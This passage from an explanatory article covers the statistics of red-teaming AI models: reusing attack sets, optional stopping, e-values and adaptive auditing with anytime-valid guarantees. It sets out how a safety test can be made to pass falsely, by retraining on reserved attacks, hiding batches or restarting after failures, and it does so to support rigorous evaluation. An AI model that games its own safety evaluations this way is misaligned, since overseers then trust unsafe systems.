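Even an honest correction can stop a test on fresh data from being confirmatory if researchers make it after seeing the outcomes. Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that their forecasts of misbehavior rates would beat forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts. With the forecasts they froze before looking at the outcomes, the p-value was 0.006. Correcting an error they later found in the rival forecasts raised it to 0.047. The correction weakened their result, but they made it after seeing the outcomes, and they warn that the final result "should not be described as confirmatory even though p < 0.05."

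### Using the same attacks again

New attacks take money and effort to create, so developers are tempted to reuse one confirmation set. Suppose three of 59 reserved attacks succeed, and the developer trains the model until those three fail. The model now passes with a p-value of 0.0485, although its failure rate on other attacks may be unchanged. Counting this as the second of two tests and halving the threshold doesn't correct for the reuse, because the developer trained the second model to pass this particular set.

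Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how to safely reuse a holdout, a dataset reserved for checking results, by limiting what analysts learn from it. In their main method, Thresholdout, analysts explore another dataset freely and consult the holdout only through a program that compares their results with it. If a result roughly agrees with the holdout, the program confirms this and discloses nothing else. Otherwise, it returns the holdout's figure with random noise added. The number of results that analysts can check this way grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided the results don't disagree with it too often.

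The paper also bounds the error rate by counting the possible messages analysts could have received from the holdout. If everything they have learned from it fits in k bits, there are at most 2^k such messages. For any fixed message, their next hypothesis is one they could have written down without access to the holdout, so an ordinary test of it has its usual error rate. Summing over all the messages gives an error rate of at most 2^k times the usual one.

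In red-teaming, this reasoning can let a tester reuse attacks without raising the upper limit on the chance of a wrong pass. Suppose an outside tester keeps 117 attacks secret and tells the developer only whether the model passed, meaning that it resisted every attack. The developer revises the model after each failure and stops at the first pass. Before the third test, the developer can have learned only that the first two versions failed, so it would build the same third version for any secret set that produced those two failures. The chance that this version passes wrongly is at most 0.0025, and the chance that any of 20 versions does so is at most 5%, the same limits as if the tester had written 117 new attacks every time.

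If the tester also reveals how many attacks succeeded, there are 117 possible messages after the first failure, and the bound on the second version's error rate rises from 0.25% to 29%. For the third version, the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. These are worst-case bounds, and the real error rate may be much lower. The attacks also have to stay secret, which is difficult if the developer runs the model on its own servers and can read the incoming prompts.

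*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to AI systems that improve themselves through many rounds of changes. Its method, REUSE, shows the system only which changes were accepted, and divides the error budget among all possible sequences of acceptances. In the paper's experiment, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classification program in each of 200 rounds. Over 30 runs with a 2,000-item test set, accepting the best-scoring change in each round produced 75 false improvements, nearly a fifth of all acceptances.

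REUSE made no false acceptances and raised accuracy by 7.0 percentage points. A Bonferroni correction over all 1,600 possible comparisons also avoided false acceptances, but raised accuracy by only 2.4 points. One likely reason is that REUSE allots much more of its budget to early rounds, when large improvements are still available. With 10,000 test items, the gap between the two methods nearly closed. Sun and colleagues didn't test REUSE on safety, which they leave for future work.

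### Reporting a score that won a search

A developer may want to publish an attack success rate rather than report that a safeguard passed. If it tries ten versions of the safeguard and reports the lowest rate, that rate is probably too low, even if the version it chose is the best of the ten. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for prompts that developers have tuned on a benchmark.

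The SIREN method starts after the developer has finished searching and frozen a shortlist of candidates. It takes a separate pool of test items and splits the whole pool in half ten times. In each split, one half is used to weight the candidates, with higher scores getting more weight, and the other half is used to measure how the weighted mix performs. The reported score is the average over the splits, and its error bar accounts for chance in both the weights and the measurements. The theory requires a fixed shortlist, a large pool and weights that change smoothly with the scores, which rules out simply picking the top candidate in each split.

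On mathematics and law questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with 11 openly available models, the winner's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average error was between −0.20 and +0.08 points.

This comparison favors SIREN because it uses the performance of SIREN's own weighted mix as the reference. The weights are nearly equal, since a candidate that scores 35% gets only about 5% more weight than one that scores 30%. The reference is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, while most developers would deploy the best candidate. When Xu and colleagues measured each method against its own target, the winner's score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24. With a shortlist of ten or fewer and over a thousand test items, luck had little effect on the scores, so there was little to correct.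 SIREN might help more in red-teaming, where samples are often smaller, but the paper includes no safety evaluation.

### Software that counts the claims

Corrections for repeated tests depend on someone counting the tests honestly, and Abuah's Tacet is meant to make the analysis program do the counting. The analyst declares how the data were produced and which observations belong together. Each claim that one system beats another then uses part of an error budget, while descriptions of the data use none of it.

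A method called alpha-investing controls a close relative of the false discovery rate without requiring the analyst to know the number of claims in advance. In Abuah's main example, a ranking of AI coding agents called SWE-bench Verified, the analyst starts with a budget of 0.025 and, for each claim, stakes half of what is left. If the claim's p-value is at or below the stake, the claim succeeds and the analyst gets a refund. Otherwise, the analyst loses the stake.

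The order in which claims are tested affects the result. In one case, a claim with a p-value of 0.002 succeeds at the opening stake of 0.0125, and the refund raises the next stake to 0.019, enough for a second claim with a p-value of 0.014. If the second claim is tested first, it fails because its p-value exceeds the opening stake. The ranking has 134 entries, which gives 8,911 pairwise claims. When Abuah tested them in an order fixed in advance, such as by submission date, Tacet supported none of them, while some random orders supported several hundred. An analyst who could choose the order after seeing the p-values could therefore look for one that made more claims significant.

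Tacet also records how an analyst selected the data. Abuah compares two medical trials that report the same p-value for a subgroup. One subgroup is patients over 65, whom the researchers could identify before treatment, and the other is patients who responded to the treatment. The p-values don't show this difference, but the program that selected the patients does. For a red team, the equivalents are "all attacks in French" and "the categories in which the model did well". Tacet permanently marks selections of the second kind and never counts tests on them as planned. It also rejects tests that assume independence when the data are declared as paired or clustered.

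Abuah tested Tacet on SWE-bench Verified and a set of reasoning tasks, but not on a safety evaluation. Tacet relies on truthful declarations, and it can't count a batch that a developer ran but never loaded into the program.

### Waiting for the next model

The protocol in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* gets its fresh data from a model that doesn't exist yet. To test it, the researchers applied 11 combinations of prompts and settings to 20 models on two tasks with no real effect. In the first, models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, and in the second, they judged which of two days' meals had fewer calories. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, the effect did not appear on the next model in 17 of 23 cases on the first task and 32 of 44 on the second. In the researchers' own preregistered run, the false effect disappeared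 in six of seven cases. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

The failures to carry over to a new model are more informative when compared with how often false effects occurred overall. On the calorie task, 24% of all usable combinations of model and settings produced a false effect. Settings that had just produced one on one model did so on the next 27% of the time, so searching for them had gained the researcher almost nothing. On the review task, the figures were 12% and 26%. Some settings evidently biased several models in the same direction, and testing on a new model does not protect against that. The false-effect rates are high partly because the researchers counted small deviations. On the calorie task they used a cut-off of 53%, whereas a test at the 0.05 level would have required 59%.

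The study didn't cover safety evaluations, and its protocol doesn't transfer directly to them, because a claim about one model can't be tested on a different one released later. But a developer could register its attack set and analysis before training produces the final snapshot. It could also tune the instructions for an automated judge on today's models, then score the published test with the next suitable model released.

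## Can testers decide when to stop as the results come in?

A developer who runs one test and always publishes the result can still get several chances to pass by checking the results as they arrive and stopping when they look favorable. This practice, called optional stopping, is tempting in red-teaming because attempts come in one at a time and an automated attacker can always make more.

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe measured how much repeated testing increases false positives in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). In one case, a researcher tosses a coin, tests after every toss whether it is fair, and stops at the first result that is significant at the 0.05 level. Statistics in Seattle's blog post *Weekend at Bernoulli’s* (2014) reproduced their table by simulating 10,000 experiments for each entry. The researcher wrongly concluded that a fair coin was biased in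 about 6% of experiments within 10 tosses, 17% within 50, 23% within 100 and 26% within 150.

*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives similar figures for trials in which researchers compare two treatments and check the results at equal intervals. The last column of the table shows the stricter threshold at each check that would bring the total error back to 5%.

| Number of looks | Chance of a type I error, testing at 0.05 each time | Threshold per look for a total of 5% |
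|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0294 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.0221 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0106 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |
| 100 | 37% | – |
| 1,000 | 53% | – |

Ten looks raise the error rate less than ten separate tests, which would raise it to 40%, because each look shares most of its data with the one before. But with enough looks, the error rate can still approach 100%. Suppose a tester looks after 100 attempts, then after 10,000, then after a million. At each later look, the attempts from earlier looks make up only 1% of the data, so the tester gets a nearly independent 5% chance of rejecting a true null. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), which deals with online experiments comparing versions of a product, gives the same limit of 100% for a tester with unlimited data.

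### Extending the 59-attempt test

Suppose a developer plans to pass a model if none of 59 attacks succeeds. One succeeds, so the developer extends the test to 93 attacks and allows one success. If a second attack succeeds, the developer extends the test to 124 attacks and allows two. Each rule would be valid if it were the only one used, because it would have at most a 5% chance of passing a model against which 5% of attacks succeed.

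| Look | Total attempts | Failures allowed | Error rate as the only test | 5% model has passed by this look | 1% model has passed by this look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 55% |
| 2 | 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 7.5% | 79% |
| 3 | 124 | 2 | 5.0% | 9.3% | 90% |

A model that misses the first look passes at the second only if it fails exactly once in the first 59 attempts and never in the next 34. At a 5% failure rate, the probability of this is 59 × 0.05 × 0.95^92, or 2.6%. The third look adds 1.8 percentage points. A developer who passes at the third look can calculate a p-value of 0.0495 or less from the 124 attempts, but the whole procedure passes a model at the 5% limit 9.3% of the time.

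Checking after every attempt up to the 124th would give the same 9.3%. The p-value first drops below 0.05 at the 59th attempt with no failures, at the 93rd with one and at the 124th with two, so the checks in between can't add any passes. Continuing past the 124th attempt does raise the error rate. A fourth look at 153 attempts, with three failures allowed, raises it to 10.6%, and a fifth at 181, with four allowed, raises it to nearly 12%.

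The last column shows why an honest developer might want to extend the test. A model with a 1% failure rate does not pass at the first look 45% of the time, through bad luck, and two extensions let most of these models pass. The extra false passes mostly go to models with failure rates near the limit. For a model with a 10% failure rate, the chance of passing rises only from 0.20% to 0.25%.

A tester who stops early because the results look bad, say after the third failure, and reports that the model did not pass only reduces the chance of a false pass. Bayesian statisticians dispute that a stopping rule should affect how strong the evidence is, but it does affect how often bad models pass.

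### Planning the looks in advance

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades, since it can be unethical to continue a trial after one treatment has clearly proved better. Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials. Researchers had fixed the number of patients beforehand in 34 of them, yet in 33 they had analyzed results while the trial was running. Of the 38 trials whose researchers answered a question about stopping early, 22 had no rule for it.

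Pocock's remedy is a group-sequential design, in which researchers decide beforehand how many times they will look at the results and use a stricter significance threshold at each look. For one trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, he supposed that the researchers had planned five looks, which requires a p-value of 0.0158 or less at any one of them. The p-value at the last look was about 0.04. That would have been significant in an ordinary test, but Pocock judged the result interesting and inconclusive.

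The same approach works for attacks. With three looks, the threshold is 0.0221, so the model passes with no failures after 75 attempts, one failure after 112, or two after 146. Because attack counts are whole numbers, a model with a 5% failure rate has a 4.3% chance of passing, a little under the target. A model with a 1% failure rate passes 85% of the time and needs about 104 attempts on average. A single planned test of 124 attempts with two failures allowed would pass it slightly more often, 87% of the time, so the main benefit of the extra looks is that tests of good models usually finish sooner.

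A popular alternative, by O'Brien and Fleming, makes early stopping very difficult and leaves the final threshold almost unchanged. *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Skovlund, 1998) lists its thresholds for three looks as 0.0006, 0.0151 and 0.0472. Skovlund applied both designs to a finished trial of the breast-cancer drug tamoxifen with 350 patients. The p-value after four years was 0.0114, so Pocock's rule would have ended the trial, while O'Brien and Fleming's would have continued it to the seventh year, when the p-value was 0.0001.

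Pocock's design has a greater disadvantage if the trial runs to the end. In Skovlund's simulations, allowing five looks reduced the power from 80% to 72% unless the researchers enrolled more patients. O'Brien and Fleming's design lost almost no power, but it suits small red-team tests badly. Reaching a p-value of 0.0006 against a 5% limit takes 145 clean attempts, and few small tests would have that many by the first look.

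Both designs depend on a schedule for looking at the results. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson stressed in 1974 that the trial protocol should state the number and timing of the looks. A developer who uses up three planned looks and then takes a fourth would exceed the false-positive rate the design allows.

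### Evidence that survives any stopping rule

A tester may not know in advance how many times they will need to check the results. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) notes that data now often arrive as a stream, and that a single test run too early will miss small effects. With e-values, the tester can check as often as they like.

An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 whenever the null is true. Large values are evidence against the null. Under the null, an e-value has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or higher, because a greater chance would push its expected value above 0.05 × 20 = 1. A tester who rejects the null when the e-value is at least 20 therefore makes a type I error at most 5% of the time. The same argument, known as Markov's inequality, gives a threshold of 1/α for any significance level α.

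To test as results come in, the tester starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it by a new factor after each attempt. Each factor must be non-negative and, given what has happened so far, have an expected value of at most 1 under the null. The running product is then an e-process, so its expected value under the null is at most 1 whenever the tester stops, as long as the decision to stop depends only on what has already happened.

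A tester might stop as soon as the evidence reaches 20 and otherwise give up after 1,000 attempts. The evidence at the stopping point is an e-value, so by Markov's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more. The same bound holds if the limit is a million attempts or any larger number, so the chance that the evidence ever reaches 20 is also at most 5%. This result is called Ville's inequality. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) gives it as the basis for tests that a researcher can stop at any time without a plan.

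Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies with 100 looks at the data and no real effect. Stopping at the first ordinary p-value below 0.05 gave false positives in 37.6% of studies, while their e-value procedure gave false positives in 2.2%.

### Betting against a 5% failure rate

An e-process can be read as the money of a gambler who starts with $1, never borrows, and bets against the null hypothesis. If the null is true, the bets are fair or unfavorable, so the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20.

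Suppose a bookmaker believes a model fails in 5% of attempts and offers fair odds on that basis. A winning $1 bet on a failure returns $20, and a winning $1 bet on a clean attempt returns $1/0.95, or about $1.05. A tester who believes the failure rate is 1% puts 99% of her money on a clean attempt and 1% on a failure. A clean attempt then multiplies her money by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and a failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.

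These factors are the probabilities of each outcome under the 1% rate divided by those under the 5% rate, which is why statisticians call the product a likelihood ratio. The unsafe null also includes rates above 5%, so the factors have to be fair or unfavorable for those too. If the true failure rate is p, the expected factor is

(1 − p) × 0.99/0.95 + p × 0.2 = 1.042 − 0.842p.

The expected factor is exactly 1 at p = 0.05 and falls as p rises, reaching 0.958 at a 10% failure rate, so it is at most 1 for every rate the null allows. The model passes when the evidence reaches 20.

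| Failures so far | Clean attempts needed | Total attempts | Total for a single ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 73 | 59 |
| 1 | 112 | 113 | 93 |
| 2 | 151 | 153 | 124 |

Each failure adds 39 to the number of clean attempts the model needs to pass. Even if the tester checks after every attempt and continues for as long as she likes, a model that fails exactly 5% of the time has only about a 4.9% chance of ever passing. A model with a 1% failure rate has a 48% chance of passing at the 73rd attempt and an 84% chance of passing within 153 attempts. If testing continues, it is certain to pass eventually, after about 122 attempts on average.

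The original 59-attempt test is also a bet of this kind. If the tester stakes all her money on a clean result every time, each clean attempt multiplies it by 1/0.95, so 59 in a row turn $1 into $20.62, but a single failure leaves her with nothing. If she holds back 1% each time, she needs 14 more clean attempts to pass but can continue after a failure.

Brannath and Fischer describe the same trade-off in medicine. They prove that e-value tests are formally equivalent to the adaptive designs used in clinical trials, which let researchers change a trial partway through. But adaptive designs usually aim to use the whole 5% error allowance, which leaves none for continuing the trial if the result falls short. E-value tests usually leave some of it unused, so a researcher can continue an inconclusive test later. After 59 clean attempts, the cautious tester has an e-value of 11.4. She can publish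 that figure, and someone else can continue from it with new attempts.

A badly chosen bet can still keep a model from passing when its failure rate is below the limit. The tester who bets on a 1% failure rate tends to lose money against any model that fails more than about 2.5% of the time, so a model with a 3% rate, which is below the limit, will probably never pass. She can hedge by splitting the starting dollar between two bets, one on a 1% rate and one on a 3% rate. The combined money is still an e-process, and the 3% model will eventually pass, after about 750 attempts on average. She may also change her bets based on earlier results, as long as she places each bet before seeing the result of that attempt.

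The method can produce error bars too. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) run a separate e-process against each possible value of a model's average score on a fixed set of questions. The values whose e-process has not yet reached 20 form a 95% confidence sequence, a range that stays valid however often the tester looks and whenever they stop. Hsu and Shekhar also tried rules for choosing the most informative question next, but on some datasets picking questions at random worked better.

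### Judges and repeated scenarios

The guarantee holds only if, under the null, every attempt has at least a 5% chance of a recorded failure given everything that came before it. A lenient judge breaks this condition. With the judge from the earlier example, which misses one in five real failures, the expected factor for a model at the 5% limit rises to 1.008, so the bets slightly favor the tester. The chance that the model ever passes rises from 4.9% to about 14%, compared with 9% for the 59-attempt test with the same judge, which ends after one batch.

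Repeated attempts on one scenario also break the condition. In the earlier example, every attack worked in 5% of scenarios and none worked in the rest, so nine of the ten attempts on each scenario were redundant. The tester still multiplies the evidence by 1.042 after each clean attempt, and she has a 66% chance (0.95^8) of reaching the 73rd clean attempt, which falls in the eighth scenario. She can restore the guarantee by drawing the scenarios at random and placing one bet per scenario.

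### The model's null and the auditor's null

Red teams also choose their next attack based on earlier results. An e-process can allow for this, but a null hypothesis about the average failure rate no longer fits, because a good attacker looks for attacks that work much better than average. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) therefore test two other null hypotheses in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. They call a subgroup of inputs a failure mode if the system's accuracy on it is below a limit q and it makes up at least a stated share of all inputs, which was 5% in their experiments.

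The model's null is that no failure mode exists. This is a version of the safe null, because rejecting it shows that the system is not robust. The auditor's null is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode, meaning that from some point within the first m observations onward, every subgroup the auditor chooses has accuracy below q. Rejecting this null means that the system has passed the audit. This null resembles the unsafe null, but it concerns only what this auditor can find.

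Both nulls can be false at once. If a system has a failure mode that the auditor is too weak to find, the system isn't robust but should still pass this audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two nulls become exact opposites as m grows without limit if the auditor's strategy is asymptotically consistent, meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the accuracy of the subgroups the auditor chooses eventually settles below q.

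Only one of the proof's two halves needs this assumption. If the auditor settles on subgroups below q, a failure mode exists, however crude the strategy was. If a failure mode exists, consistency guarantees that the auditor will eventually find it. A failed audit is therefore informative whoever the auditor is, but a pass is informative about the system as a whole only if the auditor is good enough. The paper suggests several strategies that can meet the condition, such as sampling inputs at random while learning to predict where the system goes wrong, or using algorithms designed to find the slot machine with the best payout. These strategies guarantee success only in the long run, but an actual audit has to stop at some point.

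### No pass before the budget runs out

The number m is the auditor's budget for finding a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues prove that if an audit has at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing a system, it also has at most a 5% chance of passing a deserving system before observation m. Suppose a test had a higher chance of passing a deserving system that early. The same early results could have come from a system whose failure mode the auditor was about to find and keep finding. The early results don't distinguish the two systems, so the test would also wrongly pass the second one more than 5% of the time.

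The test of the auditor's null therefore begins only at observation m. With a budget of 40 and an accuracy limit of 85%, even the largest possible bet needs 19 correct answers starting at observation 40, because (1/0.85)^19 is the first power of 1/0.85 above 20. A pass is therefore impossible before the 58th observation. The test of the model's null has no such delay, so a failure mode can show up much sooner.

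An auditor can run both tests side by side and stop when either reaches 20, without a Bonferroni correction, because the two nulls can't both be true. If the model's null is true, there is no failure mode for the auditor to find, so the auditor's null is false. The overall chance of rejecting a true null is therefore at most 5%.

Zhou and colleagues tried four ways of betting against the model's null. The simplest bets on a fixed accuracy below q, like the earlier bet on a 1% failure rate. The second uses earlier results to choose which accuracy to bet on. The other two spread the starting money over many possible starting times, so an auditor who needs a while to find a weakness doesn't lose everything in the meantime. Both rely on the fact that a weighted average of e-processes is itself an e-process.

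### Science questions and clinical notes

The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA test and simulated whether a system answered each one correctly. The minimum acceptable accuracy was 85%. The system always met it in biology and physics, but three versions fell short in chemistry. Accuracy there ranged from 25% to 40% in the worst version, from 50% to 75% in the middle one and from 60% to 77% in the mildest. A fourth version had no failure mode. The researchers ran each setting 100 times, with a budget of 40 and at most 250 observations.

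The most flexible betting method, which learned the failure rate and allowed for a late start, detected failure modes more often than the other adaptive methods. An auditor who knew from the start where the system was weak could reject the model's null hypothesis after as few as 15 to 25 observations. When no failure mode existed, no method falsely reported one in 100 runs. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is consistent with the 5% guarantee. Budgets of 10 and 70 gave similar results.

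In the second experiment, the auditor tested a real AI system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in the worst category. The overall average would pass the 83% limit, but 11 of the 28 categories were below it.

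The researchers ran this audit 40 times, with a budget of 40 and at most 400 observations. The auditor didn't know how accurate the system was in each category, but it learned to concentrate on the weak ones. The rank correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor chose it was −0.84. The same betting method again detected the problem most often and with the fewest notes, apart from an auditor that knew some weak categories in advance. A third experiment, on an image classifier that was worst at recognizing black birds, followed the same pattern.

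These results show that adaptive audits with valid error rates can be practical on small samples. However, none of the experiments involved attacks or harmful behavior, and all the auditors were automated.

### Passing a weak audit

In the first experiment, auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a failure mode. These passes were not type I errors, because the auditors would not have found the weakness and their null hypothesis was therefore false. Zhou and colleagues warn that readers could mistake such a result for evidence of general robustness, and cite the worry that badly designed red-teaming may amount to "security theater". When no failure mode existed, better auditors needed more observations before passing the system, because a strong auditor is harder to rule out.

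In Anthropic's coding tests of Claude Opus 5, the July attacker rarely succeeded, while the stronger one in September nearly always did, which shows how much results can depend on the attacker. An e-process would have let testers safely stop the July test early, but the test would still have used the weaker attacker.

The theory also assumes that the auditor samples at random from a subgroup that is large enough to count. Red teams usually write their own attacks, and a tuned attack may represent a tiny share of what real users or attackers would try. Zhou and colleagues advise auditors who generate their own test cases to describe their results in terms of the process that generated the cases. Rejecting the model's null then shows a real weakness, but it may affect fewer than the stated 5% of inputs. If the auditor finds no weakness, that result applies only to the kinds of cases the auditor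 generated.

### The largest of several e-values

Testers can use e-processes to decide when to stop a test as the results come in, but choosing which of several tests to publish is still a problem because the largest of several e-values is generally not an e-value.

In the earlier example, a developer runs 20 batches of 59 attempts on a model that fails 5% of the time, and has a 63% chance of at least one clean batch. If the tester stakes everything on clean results, each batch has an e-value of 20.62 if it is clean and zero otherwise, so its expected value is exactly 1. But the largest of the 20 e-values has an expected value of about 0.63 × 20.62, or 13, far above the limit of 1 for a valid e-value.

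The average of the 20 e-values does qualify, since its expected value is also at most 1, even if the batches depend on one another. With one clean batch and 19 others, the average is 20.62/20, or 1.03, which is almost no evidence. Because e-values are never negative, a reader who knows only the largest e-value and the number of batches can divide the first by the second to get a minimum for the average. For that minimum to reach 20, the largest of 20 e-values must reach 400, which takes 146 clean attempts in one batch with the bet on a 1% failure rate.

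Averaging the e-values is cautious. If all the batches test the same model against new attacks, the developer can multiply the e-values instead, which treats the batches as one long test. For the bet on a 1% failure rate, 20 batches with 59 failures in total give a combined e-value close to zero.

A developer can also hide batches without planning to run more than one. After an early failure, the e-value drops to about 0.2, and it may seem natural to fix a small problem in the test setup, discard the first few results and start again from 1. If the model fails 5% of the time, a tester who restarts after every failure will need about 830 attempts on average to get 73 in a row without a failure. The published e-value will be 20.3 and every attempt in the published run will be genuine, so readers can't detect the problem unless they know about the discarded attempts.

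## Does a Bayesian reading avoid the problem?

Many Bayesian statisticians think optional stopping is a problem for p-values but not for the evidence itself. They ask how much more probable the results are if the model is safe than if it is unsafe, and the tester's plans for stopping don't affect the answer. Even if they are right, this only justifies flexible stopping and doesn't make it harmless to hide batches of results.

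### Same results, different p-values

Suppose a model withstands 59 attacks and fails on the 60th. If the tester had planned 60 attempts, the p-value against the unsafe null of a 5% failure rate is the probability of at most one failure in 60, or 0.19. If she had planned to continue until the first failure, it is the probability of no failures in the first 59 attempts, or 0.0485. The model passes only under the second plan, although the attacks and its responses are the same under both.

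Berger and Wolpert (1988) discuss the classic version of this puzzle in *The Likelihood Principle*. Twelve observations produce nine ones and three zeros, and the null hypothesis is that the two are equally likely. The p-value is 0.073 if the experimenter planned to make 12 observations, and about 0.033 if she planned to stop at the third zero.

The likelihood is the probability of the observed results, treated as a function of the unknown failure rate p. For one failure in a planned 60 attempts, it is 60p(1 − p)^59, because the failure could have come at any point. If the plan was to stop at the first failure, and that came at the 60th attempt, it is p(1 − p)^59. The factor of 60 cancels when comparing two failure rates, so under either plan the results favor a rate of 1% over 5% by 0.2 × (0.99/0.95)^59, or 2.3 to 1.

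According to the likelihood principle, the likelihood function contains all the information an experiment provides about an unknown quantity, and proportional likelihood functions contain the same information. Bayesian inference follows this principle because it multiplies the prior odds by a ratio of likelihoods, in which constant factors cancel. In *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research* (1963), Edwards, Lindman and Savage concluded that stopping rules are irrelevant to interpreting data. They thought it entirely proper for researchers to keep collecting data until they had proved their point or run out of money or patience.

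The statistician Allan Birnbaum derived the principle in 1962 without assuming Bayesian methods. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two plans the tester uses, and the model then fails once, either on the 60th attempt under one plan or somewhere among the planned 60 under the other. Most statisticians accept that only the plan she used should matter, and that they can discard any detail that carries no information about the failure rate. Which plan produced the result is such a detail, because the plan with a fixed 60 attempts is 60 times as likely to have produced it, whatever the failure rate is. Together, these ideas imply that the result means the same under both plans. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo criticized this proof in 2014, and statisticians still disagree about it.

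### Do the tester's intentions matter?

Berger and Wolpert tell a story to show how odd the alternative is. A scientist has 100 observations whose average is two standard errors from zero, which is significant at the 0.05 level. A statistician asks what the scientist would have done if the result had not been significant. The scientist says he would have collected another 100 observations, so the proper threshold is 2.18 standard errors and he has to continue. With 200 observations, the average is 2.2 standard errors from zero. The statistician asks the same question again, and the answer depends on whether the scientist's grant would have been renewed. The evidence seems to depend on a funding decision that had no effect on the data.

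In *Error statistics doesn't blame for possible future crimes of QRPs* (questionable research practices), Mayo (2025) replies that this misrepresents her side of the debate. If a researcher fixes the sample at 100 and gets a p-value of 0.02, it remains 0.02 even if he might have cheated after a worse result, because the p-value depends on the procedure he followed. In *Who is allowed to cheat?* (2013), Mayo argues that a stopping rule is no more a private intention than any other part of an experiment's design. Someone who keeps trying until the data look good has run a less demanding test.

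Her reply works when the researcher fixed the sample size beforehand. The scientist in the story hadn't, and he admits he would have continued, so nothing in the record determines which p-value is correct. Red teams can avoid this dispute by writing down a plan.

In *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence*, Mayo (2018) objects that likelihoods alone don't limit how often a method misleads. One can always find a hypothesis that fits the data better than the null, such as the hypothesis that the results had to turn out exactly as they did. Peter Armitage made a similar objection to Savage at a 1959 meeting, recorded in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*. He said people would be misled if they didn't know that an experimenter had deliberately stopped once the data were far enough from a hypothesis.

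Savage answered that if one compares two hypotheses fixed in advance, the data have at most a 1 in r chance of ever favoring the false one by r to 1. The e-process in the last section relies on this guarantee, which also protects a tester who compares 1% with 5%. But Mayo points out that Armitage's example allowed for a range of alternatives.

### Priors that nobody believes

Armitage's objection applies to red-teaming too. Suppose a Bayesian tester starts with a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, and stops once the probability that the rate is below 5% reaches 95%. She will pass a model after 58 attempts with no failures, 92 with one or 123 with two. Each number is one lower than in the ordinary test that a developer keeps extending. A model that fails exactly 5% of the time has a 9.7% chance of passing by the 123rd attempt, and it is certain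 to pass eventually if she keeps testing indefinitely.

A Bayesian can defend the tester's probabilities as right on average over the prior. If models' failure rates followed that prior, at least 95% of the models she passed would have failure rates below 5%. But the prior implies that half of all models fail more than half the time, which no tester believes about a model nearly ready for release. Among models close to the 5% limit, she will be wrong more often.

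de Heide and Grünwald (2017) make this distinction in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*. They simulated experiments that stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 or after 25 observations. When they drew the true effects from the prior, the stated odds were accurate. When they fixed the effect at one plausible value instead, the odds were somewhat off with a fixed sample size and much too high, on average, after early stopping. They conclude that only Bayesians who really believe their priors can ignore stopping rules, and that even those are more exposed to a poor choice of prior if they stop early.

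Most priors used in practice are chosen by convention. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice for yes-or-no data, puts about ten times as much probability on rates within one percentage point of 0% or 100% as on rates between 49% and 51%. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who used this prior whether they would accept a bet that was favorable under it, and most refused.

Jeffreys' prior also depends on the stopping rule, as Berger and Wolpert acknowledge. For the model that first fails on its 60th attempt, it gives an 89% probability of a failure rate below 5% if the tester planned 60 attempts, but 95% if she planned to stop at the first failure. A conventional Bayesian analysis can therefore still depend on the tester's plans, which the likelihood principle was meant to prevent.

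### When readers see only the best batch

The argument so far assumes that the reader has seen every attempt. Patra and Jha distinguish two parts of a study's design: monitoring, which includes decisions about when to stop, and selection, which determines what researchers report. The likelihood principle makes the stopping rule irrelevant only if the reader has the data. When a developer publishes only some of its results, the reader's data are the published report, whose likelihood depends on the rule that produced it.

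Berger and Wolpert handle incomplete observations in the same way. If a procedure conceals part of the data, the likelihood is the total probability of all the results that would have led to the same report. A single clean batch of 59 attempts favors a 1% failure rate over 5% by 0.99^59 to 0.95^59, or 11.4 to 1. If the reader learns only that the best of 20 batches was clean, the likelihood is the probability of at least one clean batch in 20. That probability is almost 100% at a 1% failure rate and 63% at 5%, so the ratio is only 1.6 to 1.

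| Batches run | Ratio in favor of 1% over 5% if the best batch is clean | Probability of 1%, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4 | 92% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 82% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 72% |
| 20 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 100 | 1.01 | 50% |

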